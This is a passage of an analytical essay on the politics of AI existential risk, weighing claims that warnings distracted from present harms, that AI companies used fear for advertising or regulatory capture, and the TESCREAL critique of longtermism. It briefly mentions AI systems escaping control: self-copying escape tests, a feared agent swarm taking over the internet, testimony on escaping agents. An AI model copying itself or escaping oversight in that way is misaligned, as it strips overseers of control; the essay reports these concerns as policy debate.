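The first was Biden's executive order, which covered bias, fraud, privacy and jobs at length. The second was that Google searches for most present harms, and for the people and organisations that campaign about them, were at least as common after the warnings of spring 2023 as before. The third was that prominent critics, among them Whittaker, Emily Bender and Arvind Narayanan, gained Twitter followers faster during and after the warnings. The fourth was that foundations kept funding organisations that work on present harms. The last was a comparison with environmentalism,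 where rich countries had largely dealt with air pollution before they took up climate change.

Grunewald rightly called each of these weak on its own. He also built a statistical model of the searches to try to separate interest in existential risk from interest in AI generally. Most of its estimates were too close to zero to mean much, but the one for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, was clearly positive. Two were negative: when searches for existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of their usual variation), searches for copyright fell by 0.3 and searches for AI ethics by 0.1. The model assumes that nothing else drives both kinds of search, which is unlikely, so neither the positive nor the negative estimates deserve much weight.

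The warnings about existential risk probably made the best-known members of the AI ethics community more famous, and the follower counts may reflect this. Journalists who write about a frightening prediction usually want someone to dispute it, and in 2023 they called the critics. It is harder to say whether that fame helped the critics change any laws.

### Legislators' time and agencies' money

Testing the strongest form of the distraction claim would require counting hearings, staff hours and budgets by subject, before and after the spring of 2023, and comparing them with what would have happened without the warnings. None of these studies does that, so the evidence consists of particular decisions.

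The record in Congress mostly contradicts the claim that existential risk crowded out attention to present harms. Only one of Chuck Schumer's nine AI forums had "doomsday" in its title. Between June and November 2023, members introduced bipartisan bills on privacy technology, workers' rights, deepfakes, elections and the labelling of AI-made content. Introducing a bill is easy, and most of these did not advance, but neither did licensing, the remedy most associated with the safety framing.

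Congress had also neglected present harms before it began discussing extinction. In July 2022, four months before ChatGPT was released, a House committee voted 53 to 2 for a national privacy bill that would have restricted discriminatory uses of personal data, but the full House never voted on it. Versions of a bill requiring companies to assess their automated decisions for bias had been before Congress since 2019. Anyone who blames existential risk for the lack of such laws after 2023 also has to explain why Congress passed none earlier.

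Congress also had more than one chance to act on AI. In May 2025 President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The law addresses a present harm, and nearly every member of the House voted for it. Members were still drafting broader AI bills in 2026. Venkatasubramanian's fear was reasonable in 2023, given Congress's poor record on technology, but Congress has stayed interested in AI longer than he expected.

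The critics' argument is stronger for summits. The Bletchley Park summit lasted two days, so time spent on loss of control left less for other subjects. The organisers defended their focus by saying that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with bias, misinformation and lost jobs. That is a sensible defence if those processes and governments do deal with them. Kamala Harris apparently did not want to leave present harms to others, and raised the subject herself in London on the day the summit opened.

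The clearest example of money changing purpose also comes from Britain. The £100 million for Ian Hogarth's taskforce went to safety research, although the government had originally meant it for the adoption of AI. There is no sign that the money would otherwise have gone to work on discrimination.

In November 2025, three months after the EU's duties on makers of the most powerful models took effect, the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants. The Commission's reasons were that the technical standards were not ready and that companies complained about the burden. Neither has much to do with extinction, so the order of events alone doesn't show that concern about catastrophe displaced concern about discrimination.

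The British institute is stronger evidence for the critics, because it kept its work on loss of control and dropped bias, which is the choice they had feared. But the announcement also ruled out work on free speech, and it came just after JD Vance's speech in Paris. Ministers may have dropped bias because it had become an awkward subject in Washington, rather than to give staff more time to work on loss of control.

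## Did AI companies promote fear to serve their own interests?

Many critics who thought talk of existential risk distracted governments from present harms also suspected that AI companies wanted this distraction. The heads of three AI companies had signed the extinction statement while competing to build the systems it was about, so it was reasonable to ask what they gained. The usual answers mix three claims that need different evidence.

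The *advertising claim* is that warnings about a product make it sound powerful. Bristow and colleagues note that talk of extinction can also attract investors and recruits, because it makes the work sound important. In *The AI Con* (2025), Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna treat both those who promise an AI paradise and those who predict an AI apocalypse as promoters of the same overhyped product.

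The *deflection claim* is that companies talk about future systems so that governments will regulate those and leave present products alone. It adds a motive to the distraction claim. Examples include Meredith Whittaker's complaint about a ghost story that hijacks attention, and a 2023 Scientific American article in which Hanna and Bender accused corporate laboratories of pointing regulators towards imaginary scenarios.

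The *barrier claim* is that AI companies promote fear to justify rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told the Australian Financial Review in October 2023 that some large companies were creating fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI (models that anyone can download and adapt). The same week, Yann LeCun accused Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei by name of attempting *regulatory capture*, in which an industry shapes the rules that govern it for its own benefit. Ng and LeCun also had interests in the debate, since Ng invested in AI start-ups and LeCun's employer, Meta, gave its models away.

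The deflection and barrier claims are harder to reconcile than critics tend to assume. The first is that the companies wanted to escape regulation, and the second is that they wanted more of it. Both can be true only if the companies wanted rules that would burden rivals but leave their own current products alone.

### Baptists and bootleggers

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and benefit from it. One of his examples was the American airline regulator, which had not allowed any new major airline since its creation in 1938. A company already in the market may gain from a rule that keeps others out, even if the rule also burdens the company. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, applies Stigler's theory to AI companies.

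In 1983 Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, described how such rules win public support. Baptists in the American South campaigned for laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they sincerely thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked the same laws because legal shops had to close for the day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the ban, and the bootleggers had money to reward them. The two groups didn't need to meet.

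A bootlegger's support for a law is a good reason to read its details, though it is no evidence about whether alcohol does harm. Bootleggers want the government to close liquor shops, but they don't want it to send more police after illegal stills. If AI companies were using public fear in this way, we would expect them to have backed rules that hurt their rivals more than themselves and resisted the others.

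### Altman's licensing proposal

On 16 May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license any AI work above a certain scale of capability and be able to revoke those licences. He also wanted audits by independent experts and safety standards that included tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape.

Altman made little effort to frighten the senators. Three months earlier, OpenAI had written in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that it would operate as if the risks of general AI were existential. But when Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's 2015 remark about the threat to humanity and asked for his biggest nightmare, Altman talked about jobs, which Blumenthal had just named as his own biggest nightmare. After another witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman had not really answered, Altman said his worst fear was that the industry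 would do significant harm to the world.

In Yandle's terms, the Baptists were people such as Jeff Alstott and Jason Matheny at RAND, who wanted licensing because they feared catastrophe, and OpenAI was the possible bootlegger. How much OpenAI stood to gain depended on who would need a licence. If a licence cost $20 million a year in tests, lawyers and security, a company with revenue of $1 billion would spend 2 percent of it on the licence, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million could not afford one and would close if every developer had to have one. If the rule covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, the start-up would owe nothing, and the licence would protect the leading companies only from rivals almost as rich as they were.

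Altman described something like the second design when he told the senators he did not want to slow down start-ups or open-source projects. Six days later, he and two OpenAI co-founders called for an international body that could inspect advanced systems, require audits and restrict their use, as Antena 3's *Echipa din spatele ChatGPT face apel la reglementare* reports. They wrote that developers of much less capable models should not need licences.

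Critics doubted that the rule would stay so narrow. Suresh Venkatasubramanian told Politico that the message to lawmakers was "You should be scared out of your mind, and only I can help you". Like Deborah Raji, he expected licensing to favour the leading companies. They have a point even if the threshold is high, because to write the tests the agency would probably hire from, or at least consult, the few companies that had built such models.

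Other large companies were split on licensing, although the barrier claim implies that they would support it. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, endorsed licensing that month. IBM's witness at the same hearing preferred to regulate particular uses of AI and build on existing agencies, and Google also wanted to leave oversight mostly to existing regulators. Jack Clark of Anthropic rejected licensing because it looked like picking winners, though his company could probably have afforded a licence. Self-interest might also explain his position, since Anthropic was a two-year-old challenger and Clark may have worried that the government would favour OpenAI.

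The campaigners and the AI companies knew each other, unlike Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers. Politico reported that in 2016 Altman had led a $50 million investment in Asana, the software company of Dustin Moskovitz, who financed Open Philanthropy. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI policy at Open Philanthropy, sat on Anthropic's board. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once been Dario Amodei's roommate. In September 2023, Matheny joined the trust that helps choose Anthropic's directors. These ties are a good reason not to treat the campaigners' support for licensing as independent of the industry. But they do not show that the companies directed the campaigners, and Matheny and Clark disagreed about licensing.

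Altman later stopped supporting licensing. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before companies could release powerful AI would be disastrous for America's lead. By then OpenAI had more competitors, including xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek, so a barrier to entry would have helped it more than in 2023. A company seeking regulatory capture would have pressed harder for licensing. Altman seems to have told each committee roughly what it hoped to hear. In 2023 he said that OpenAI would accept rules, and in 2025 that America would beat China.

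### The tobacco comparison

Kayser-Bril gave the fullest version of the deflection claim in April 2026. He starts with a December 1953 meeting at the Plaza Hotel in New York, where the heads of several American cigarette companies discussed the evidence that smoking was dangerous. They decided to ask for more research rather than fight the findings directly, and other industries copied them. In a trial in March 2026, he writes, experts for Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence was too weak to blame their products for addiction.

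He thinks AI companies have found a new method. They draw attention to an enormous future danger, which makes present harms seem small and suggests that only the companies can control what they have made. He observes that even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of accidents. He doubts that the executives agreed on this method in a secret meeting, and thinks they more likely saw how well the story worked and kept telling it.

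The AI and tobacco cases thus mostly differ, since cigarette makers denied that their product killed people and AI executives say that theirs might. The evidence about tobacco is also better. Historians can prove what the industry was doing because lawsuits forced it to release millions of internal documents, including a 1969 memo in which an executive called doubt "our product". Nobody has published anything comparable from an AI company. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI did make public some early emails in which the founders privately discussed the dangers of superhuman AI, years before they had anything to sell. The emails suggest that their concern was sincere, though Altman was also seeking money from Musk, who was known to be afraid of AI.

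Kayser-Bril argues that the EU's AI Act threatened the companies' profits and that they used the warnings of 2023 to divert attention from it. OpenAI did try to soften the Act. In a paper sent to European officials, which TIME published in June 2023, the company argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not count as high-risk in themselves. The strictest duties would then fall on businesses that used the model for something sensitive, such as hiring. The text that Parliament approved that month did not treat general-purpose AI as inherently high-risk.

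However, OpenAI wrote the paper in September 2022, before ChatGPT came out and before the public warnings. The paper made an ordinary argument about which company in a supply chain should be responsible, and that argument did not depend on fear of extinction. The later warnings did not protect OpenAI from EU regulation either, since the final Act added duties for the makers of general-purpose models.

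Kayser-Bril also writes that Ursula von der Leyen praised the companies' voluntary rules seconds after quoting the extinction statement, and that a few months later she pushed to weaken much of the Act. If he means the Commission's proposal to delay the rules for high-risk uses, that proposal came more than two years after the speech.

OpenAI's call for an international body in May 2023 is better evidence for the deflection claim. Its leaders wrote that the risks of existing systems seemed comparable to those of other internet technologies. They also warned that applying the standards meant for far more powerful systems to much less capable models would weaken the focus on the powerful ones. Two days later Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, though he soon said that it had no plans to leave. OpenAI was asking for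 strict control of systems that did not exist, with lighter rules for the product it was selling. Its leaders may well have believed this was the right policy, but it was also the one that would cost the company least.

### California's SB 1047

In 2024 a California bill tested whether the companies' support for binding rules was sincere. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced the bill, SB 1047, in February. Its final version covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ operations, the computing threshold in President Biden's order. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down completely and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued developers who failed in these duties if their model contributed to mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The political arm of the Center for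 AI Safety was one of the bill's sponsors.

The bill was close to what Altman had described to the Senate, except that it did not require a licence. OpenAI opposed it anyway, arguing that it would slow innovation and that the federal government should set such rules. Google and Meta also opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, including one to prevent the state from suing over poor safety practices before any harm had occurred. Wiener accepted many of them, and Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply, supported the bill, as did more than 100 current and former employees of the leading AI companies.

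Ng and LeCun also opposed the bill because they thought it would harm open-source AI. They had accused large companies of spreading fear to get rules like these, but most of those companies opposed the bill too. Newsom vetoed it that September. He was concerned about the burden on California's AI companies, according to Swoboda and colleagues, and argued that focusing on the largest models overlooked smaller, specialised ones that could be just as disruptive.

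SB 1047 is an imperfect test of the claim that AI companies promoted fear to win rules that would shut out competitors. The bill did not require permission to build a model, so it would have cost OpenAI money without keeping rivals out, and a company seeking protection from competition would oppose such a law. But if the companies had been spreading fear to obtain expensive rules, they should have liked something about a bill that only the richest developers would have had to obey. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI, Google and Meta did not want California to impose binding duties on them, whatever their leaders said about extinction.

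A later report from Washington, Sanger and Volz's *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, similarly suggests that technology executives used their influence to stop rules. Michael Garcia, who worked on policy at the federal cybersecurity agency until June 2026, told them that executives would call President Trump when they heard about a possible new policy they disliked, and that the policy would then be changed or dropped. He did not say which executives.

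### People with no product to sell

AI companies cannot have invented the fear of AI as marketing, because Turing and Wiener expressed it decades before any of these companies existed. But the companies may still have made use of it, just as bootleggers profited from alcohol restrictions that Baptists supported, without having invented the Baptists' religion.

Many of the people who warn about AI have given something up to do so. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million. OpenAI later said it would not take the shares back. In September 2026 he testified to a Senate subcommittee about AI agents that escape control. That month Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, and he thought AI was already progressing too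 fast. Joe Benton left a safety team at Anthropic to "hold AI companies accountable", according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026).

Zvi Mowshowitz uses such cases against both the advertising claim and the barrier claim. He writes that AI companies discourage employees from talking about existential risk, mostly through cultural pressure and sometimes by withholding permission, and that Anthropic is especially strict. He argues that companies trying to spread fear would not silence the people best able to spread it, and that the most worried employees would not feel they had to resign before speaking out. Swoboda and colleagues cite a July 2024 complaint in which whistleblowers told the US financial regulator that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from reporting safety risks to the authorities.

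This is strong evidence against a general campaign of fear but weaker evidence against a controlled one, because a company that profits from warnings would still want its chief executive to choose the wording. A vague remark about the future power of AI may help sales, but an engineer's account of a recent failure will probably lead to a subpoena.

Reporters who know the executives tend to think they mean what they say. After the White House's AI adviser accused Clark of seeking regulatory capture through fear, Albergotti (2025) concluded in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He also quotes the AI safety commentator Liron Shapira, who agrees that Anthropic's employees are genuinely concerned but thinks this makes matters worse, because anybody may feel entitled to build frontier AI if the most worried people in the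 industry are building it.

### A warning before a share sale

The claim that AI companies use fear as advertising is older than ChatGPT. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version for fear of misuse, which some researchers called a publicity stunt. OpenAI released the full model nine months later, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. By 2026 the companies had much more to gain from publicity, because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and OpenAI was expected to follow.

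On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that progress had sped up drastically since the summer because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. He also pointed to the July attack on Hugging Face, and feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of agents might take over the entire internet, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He mentioned that Anthropic's earlier support for regulation had brought accusations of hype and regulatory capture.

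His plan had three steps. First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Anthropic committed to this immediately, promising evaluators desks, badges and laptops. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states, including China.

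The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) cites experts who thought the two companies' warnings could help them win political influence and appeal to investors. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the political scientist Karpf noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was very concerned, but not enough to delay the company's share sale. Anthropic went public on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion at a value of about $1.5 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. Its filing for investors described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of its model, Claude, could help build the next, and presented this as a possible competitive advantage. Two months earlier, Amodei had told the public that the same process could advance faster than humans could control it.

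This is the best evidence yet for the advertising claim, because it shows that Anthropic used the same ability as both a warning and a selling point. It does not show that Amodei exaggerated the danger to raise the price of its shares. A company selling shares has to tell investors what makes it valuable, and Amodei had been warning about AI since *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016.

The July incident also made fear less useful as advertising. As a result of it, OpenAI faced a lawsuit, a subpoena from California's attorney general and a federal investigation that also covered Anthropic. The writer Jasmine Sun said in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that the American left had largely distrusted AI safety people because it saw them as part of the same Silicon Valley tribe as the companies. She credited Senator Bernie Sanders with doing more than anybody to persuade the left that the risk was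 not "a fake marketing tactic".

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, instead revived the deflection claim, telling the Los Angeles Times that people were once again discussing existential risk while giving less priority to existing dangers, such as military AI systems that kill people. The article also lists data centres, surveillance and uncontrolled hacking among the subjects the companies would rather avoid. Hacking is an odd choice, since Amodei built his argument on it. Anthropic had not avoided the military question either, as it was in a legal battle with the government over limits on the defence department's use of its models. The complaint is more convincing about data centres, which were provoking local opposition and hardly fit into an essay on runaway agents.

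### Who benefits from a slower pace?

Amodei's second step is the most relevant to the bootlegger argument. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, because such agreements usually hurt customers. Amodei wanted the American government to permit some coordination of this kind, and wrote that it would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The problem he described is real, since a company that slows down alone may lose its customers to a less careful one, but a cartel (a group of firms that agree not to compete) would ask for the same permission.

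The Chinese newspaper Global Times accused Amodei of trying to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies", Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Altman agreed with the call for a slower pace but saw no need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before starting on safety, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. Karpf objected that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest cannot be aligned. He pointed out that banking supervisors, Amodei's model for his evaluators, get results only because the government can impose serious penalties.

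Amodei partly answered this objection in a second essay on 30 November. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he proposed a binding law for frontier companies that would exempt smaller ones. Regulators could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build the next one. States could set stricter rules, and companies would remain liable for the harm they caused.

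If Congress passed such a law, it would be hard to call it deflection, because the rules would apply to models that Anthropic is training and using now. It would not burden small companies either. But a rival trying to reach the frontier would face the same tests and delays as the leaders with less money, so the law might still protect them. Since Amodei wants the law to allow a slower pace for everyone, it might also preserve the companies' current ranking.

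Anthropic's lobbying did not always match Dario Amodei's essays. That autumn somebody leaked a draft bill that the company had shared with Congress. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it "not clearly superior to passing nothing", because it would have overridden so much state law. Nathan Calvin of the nonprofit Encode AI listed other choices that he thought contradicted the company's mission, including large deals for computing power and heavy spending on automating AI research. Amodei answered by citing choices that had cost Anthropic money, such as refusing to sell to Chinese companies, delaying a model called Mythos, and supporting SB 53, a Californian safety law. Mowshowitz reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei opposed a broad federal override of state laws in that essay.

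Anthropic also began to slow down slightly on its own. It adopted a 14-day waiting period, far shorter than the one Amodei wanted the law to require, and postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. One morning's share price is weak evidence, but investors evidently did not think caution would ruin the company. They might even prefer caution if they expected competitors to slow down too.

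### OpenAI's capability limits

Hours after Amodei's second essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would rise as safety methods improved. Altman wrote that this was not a natural position for him, adding, "I love technological acceleration, but I love people more", as quoted in Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'*.

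Their suggestion to use perplexity as the measure came from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had published the idea eight days earlier, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations.

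Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that Altman and Brockman gave governments no specific role and did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that did not. OpenAI calculates its own perplexity on internal code, so outsiders cannot verify the figures, and Pachocki admitted that they are hard to compare between companies.

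The proposal would limit future models but sets no date, inspector or penalty, which is what one would expect if the deflection claim were true. It gives little support to the barrier claim, because an agreement among the leading companies imposes nothing on anyone else. Brockman had also helped to finance Leading the Future, a political fund that fights strict state laws on AI. In OpenAI's favour, it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models that September, at what it called a "real competitive cost" (quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). It also agreed to publish its perplexity figures, which competitors would like to see. But OpenAI and Anthropic both kept releasing advanced models after their leaders had called for a slower pace, as the Washington Post noted in a report mentioned in ANI's *Human control must set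 limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement against the company. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) counted at least 80 prominent signatories. They wrote that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and that people must reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". They accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, weakening its own safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". Max Tegmark, who signed, said Anthropic's leaders warned of extinction in public and boasted to investors in private.

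In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the pledge that critics mention most, a promise to pause development on its own if it could not make its models safe enough. Competition explains the change more easily than a wish to spread fear does, because a company that wanted to look both dangerous and responsible would have had good reason to keep the promise.

Mint reports that the phrase "self-serving regulation" refers to a different allegation from the barrier claim. The Center for AI Safety says Anthropic tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight. If so, Anthropic behaved like an ordinary company that wants fewer duties, much as OpenAI did in Brussels. Anyone who thinks Anthropic promotes fear to obtain heavy regulation has to explain why some of the most worried people in the field accuse it of making regulation lighter.

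Some signatories have interests of their own, including Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, which promotes open-source AI. Both people who want faster progress and people who want to stop it signed, so the list is poor evidence that they agree on anything other than their view of Anthropic.

The statement counts more strongly against the idea that the safety community works as a front for the industry. In 2023 Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction, and critics took this as a sign that campaigners and companies wanted the same thing. Three years later the center tried to turn investors against the company with the closest ties to its own movement, shortly before a sale that would make many people in that movement rich.

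## Was the rise driven by an ideology?

Émile Torres told Hendrix in 2024 that profit explains nearly everything most companies do, but half or less of what AI companies do. Google and Microsoft put billions into general AI because they expected a return. Torres argues that the founders of the leading laboratories also acted on a shared set of beliefs.

Torres and Timnit Gebru set out that argument in a 2024 paper, *The TESCREAL bundle*. Torres coined the acronym for seven overlapping movements and beliefs, and described each of them in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*:

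- *Transhumanism* is the belief that people should use technology to re-engineer the human species, for example to live indefinitely or think far better.
- *Extropianism* was the first organised transhumanist movement, in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and stressed perpetual progress.
- *Singularitarianism* is the belief that technology will soon advance faster than we can understand, perhaps through an intelligence explosion.
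- *Cosmism*, in its modern form, looks forward to people merging with machines and spreading through the universe.
- *Rationalism* is the community around Yudkowsky's forum LessWrong, which tries to improve human reasoning.
- *Effective altruism* applies similar methods to doing good.
- *Longtermism* grew out of effective altruism in the early 2010s.

Torres calls anyone linked to more than one of these ideologies a "TESCREAList", and counts Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Sam Bankman-Fried among them.

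### From eugenics to general AI

Eugenics is the attempt to improve a population by controlling who has children. Gebru and Torres describe two waves of it, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), Jaiswal's summary of their paper. The first began with the Victorian scientist Francis Galton. Its supporters wanted people with desirable traits to have more children and people they considered unfit to have none. The second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering raised the prospect of improving people within a single generation.

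The biologist Julian Huxley connects eugenics to transhumanism. Torres recounts in Truthdig's *Longtermism and Eugenics* that Huxley presided over the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962 and promoted the idea that the human species could "transcend itself" by controlling heredity. A second source for this part of the history, Riskin (2026), writes in *Eugenics and the Modern Synthesis, Part II* that Huxley personified the meeting of genetics, eugenics and modern evolutionary theory.

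Bostrom and Yudkowsky both took part in the Extropian movement, and their writing later influenced the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI. Gebru and Torres see general AI as the last step in this history, in which people who once hoped to breed or engineer superior humans try to build a superior mind instead.

Transhumanists answer that, unlike the old eugenicists, they would leave the choice to individuals and parents rather than use force. Gebru and Torres doubt that the difference is so great, because they find the old attitudes in the new movements, especially a preoccupation with IQ. Their evidence includes an email to the Extropian mailing list in which Bostrom claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people. Bostrom apologised in 2023 and said he repudiated the email, but Torres objects that he never took back the claim about intelligence. Bostrom also once listed among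 existential risks the possibility that less intellectually talented people would outbreed the rest.

Some links in this chain are better supported than others. Huxley's connection to eugenics is documented, as are the friendships and investments that joined the Extropians to the AI companies. But the step from improving heredity to building a machine is mostly an analogy. Someone can want general AI in order to cure cancer or get rich, with no view about which humans are superior.

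Gebru and Torres also argue that people who promise utopia and people who warn of extinction share a worldview, calling the two predictions "two sides of the same coin". A machine able to end disease and settle the stars would also be able to kill everyone. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI, while the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen considers building it a moral obligation. Both assume that machines far more intelligent than people are possible, may come soon and will determine the future. Andreessen seems not to have minded the label, since his Twitter profile read "TESCREAList" for a while.

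### The longtermist calculation

Torres objects most to longtermism, because it seems to justify sacrificing people alive today. For example, if humanity lived on Earth for another billion years, with a steady population of 8 billion who each live for 80 years, 100 million people would be born every year, and 10¹⁷ (a hundred thousand trillion) over the whole period. A donor could either save a million people from a disease for certain, or pay for research that slightly lowers the risk of imminent extinction. The expected number of lives saved by the research is the reduction in risk multiplied by the number of people who would die or never be born if humanity went extinct.

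| What the donor pays for | Expected lives saved, counting only people alive now | Expected lives saved, counting future people too |
|---|---|---|
| A certain cure for a million people | 1 million | 1 million |
| A cut in extinction risk of one in a billion | 8 | About 100 million |
| A cut in extinction risk of one percentage point | 80 million | About 1,000 trillion |

In the second row, research that would save eight people by the ordinary count is worth a hundred times as much as the cure once future people are included. Bostrom used much larger numbers. Truthdig quotes him as supposing a 1 percent chance that the future could hold 10⁵² digital lives. He concluded that cutting existential risk by "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point" was worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives. His figures actually give a result ten billion times larger than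 that. Critics dislike the method partly because, with numbers this big, an error of that size makes no difference to the conclusion.

The calculation needs several assumptions that people can reasonably reject. One is that failing to bring a person into existence is a loss comparable to a death, although nobody exists to suffer it. Another is that humanity, once saved, will go on surviving. If other dangers carried a one in ten chance of extinction every century, humanity could expect to last only about another thousand years, leaving 10¹¹ future lives instead of 10¹⁷. Cutting the risk by one in a billion would then save about a hundred people, far fewer than the cure would. The more dangerous someone thinks the world is in general, the less this argument supports preventing any single danger. The donor must also trust an estimate of one in a billion that nobody can check, even though the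 research could just as well raise the risk by that much.

Ozy Brennan, who is sympathetic to effective altruism, replies in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that hardly anyone reasons this way in practice. Brennan points out that people who worry about AI generally expect it soon and think the danger is substantial. Philosophers in these movements do discuss cases where a tiny chance of an enormous benefit justifies something terrible, but mostly as paradoxes they would like to solve. Large effective altruist funders, such as Open Philanthropy, also divide their money between present and future people.

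The third row of the table shows why most arguments for AI safety don't need to count future generations. The median researcher in the 2018 survey that Huw Price cited gave a 5 percent chance of an outcome such as extinction. Anyone who believes that figure, and thinks a programme could lower it by one percentage point, should expect the programme to save 80 million living people. Lowering the chance by even one in 8,000 would save as many people, in expectation, as the certain cure. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of possible research, justifies its focus on extinction without such a calculation, on the grounds that human survival is a concrete goal that most people agree is important.

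Other arguments do depend on valuing future people. If only living people count, a disaster that kills 99 percent of humanity is almost as bad as one that kills everyone, with 80 million fewer deaths. For a longtermist, extinction is far worse, because nearly all the value at stake lies in the future people who would never exist. Truthdig quotes Yudkowsky's answer when asked how many people could be allowed to die to prevent general AI. He said that enough should survive to reproduce and feed themselves, because there would still be "a chance of reaching the stars someday". That answer makes little sense unless the future matters more than the lives of nearly everyone now alive. A pause lasting generations is a milder case, in which people living today would miss out on cures and mostly their descendants would benefit.

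Brennan thinks Torres and longtermists really disagree about facts, since anyone who expects AI to kill us within 30 years will worry about it whatever their philosophy. That is right when the estimated risk is large and the remedy imposes a fairly small burden, as most of the measures governments considered in 2023 did. Philosophy becomes decisive when the risk is tiny or the burden is very large.

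Longtermism may depend on the arguments for AI risk more than those arguments depend on longtermism. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that many longtermists name AI as the leading existential risk of this century. If the arguments for that risk turned out to be weak, the case for putting the far future ahead of poverty, global health and climate change would weaken too.

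### A religion for atheists?

Torres also calls TESCREALism a religion for atheists. Its heaven is a future people build for themselves, and its God is general AI, which becomes a demon if it turns on its makers. Believers who die too early can have their bodies frozen in the hope of resurrection. An essay from the Social Science Research Council compares the singularity with old prophecies in which chaos comes before lasting peace. It concludes that, because of these similarities, the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

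That conclusion doesn't follow, because nuclear war also resembles the Book of Revelation and is a real danger. A prediction about AI that looks like a prophecy deserves extra suspicion, especially if its date keeps moving, but only evidence about AI systems can show whether it is wrong. Brennan replies that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and that there is nothing sinister about doing so.

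The comparison is more useful for examining what "existential risk" means. Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the issue of First Monday in which the TESCREAL paper appeared, told Hendrix that in this way of thinking, failing to reach utopia counts by definition as dystopia. Bostrom's definition lends him some support, because it includes the permanent loss of humanity's potential. A peaceful world that stayed on Earth forever and never developed much further could therefore qualify as an existential catastrophe, though many voters would call it a good outcome. A minister who uses the term may not know that it includes a hope that humanity will expand into space.

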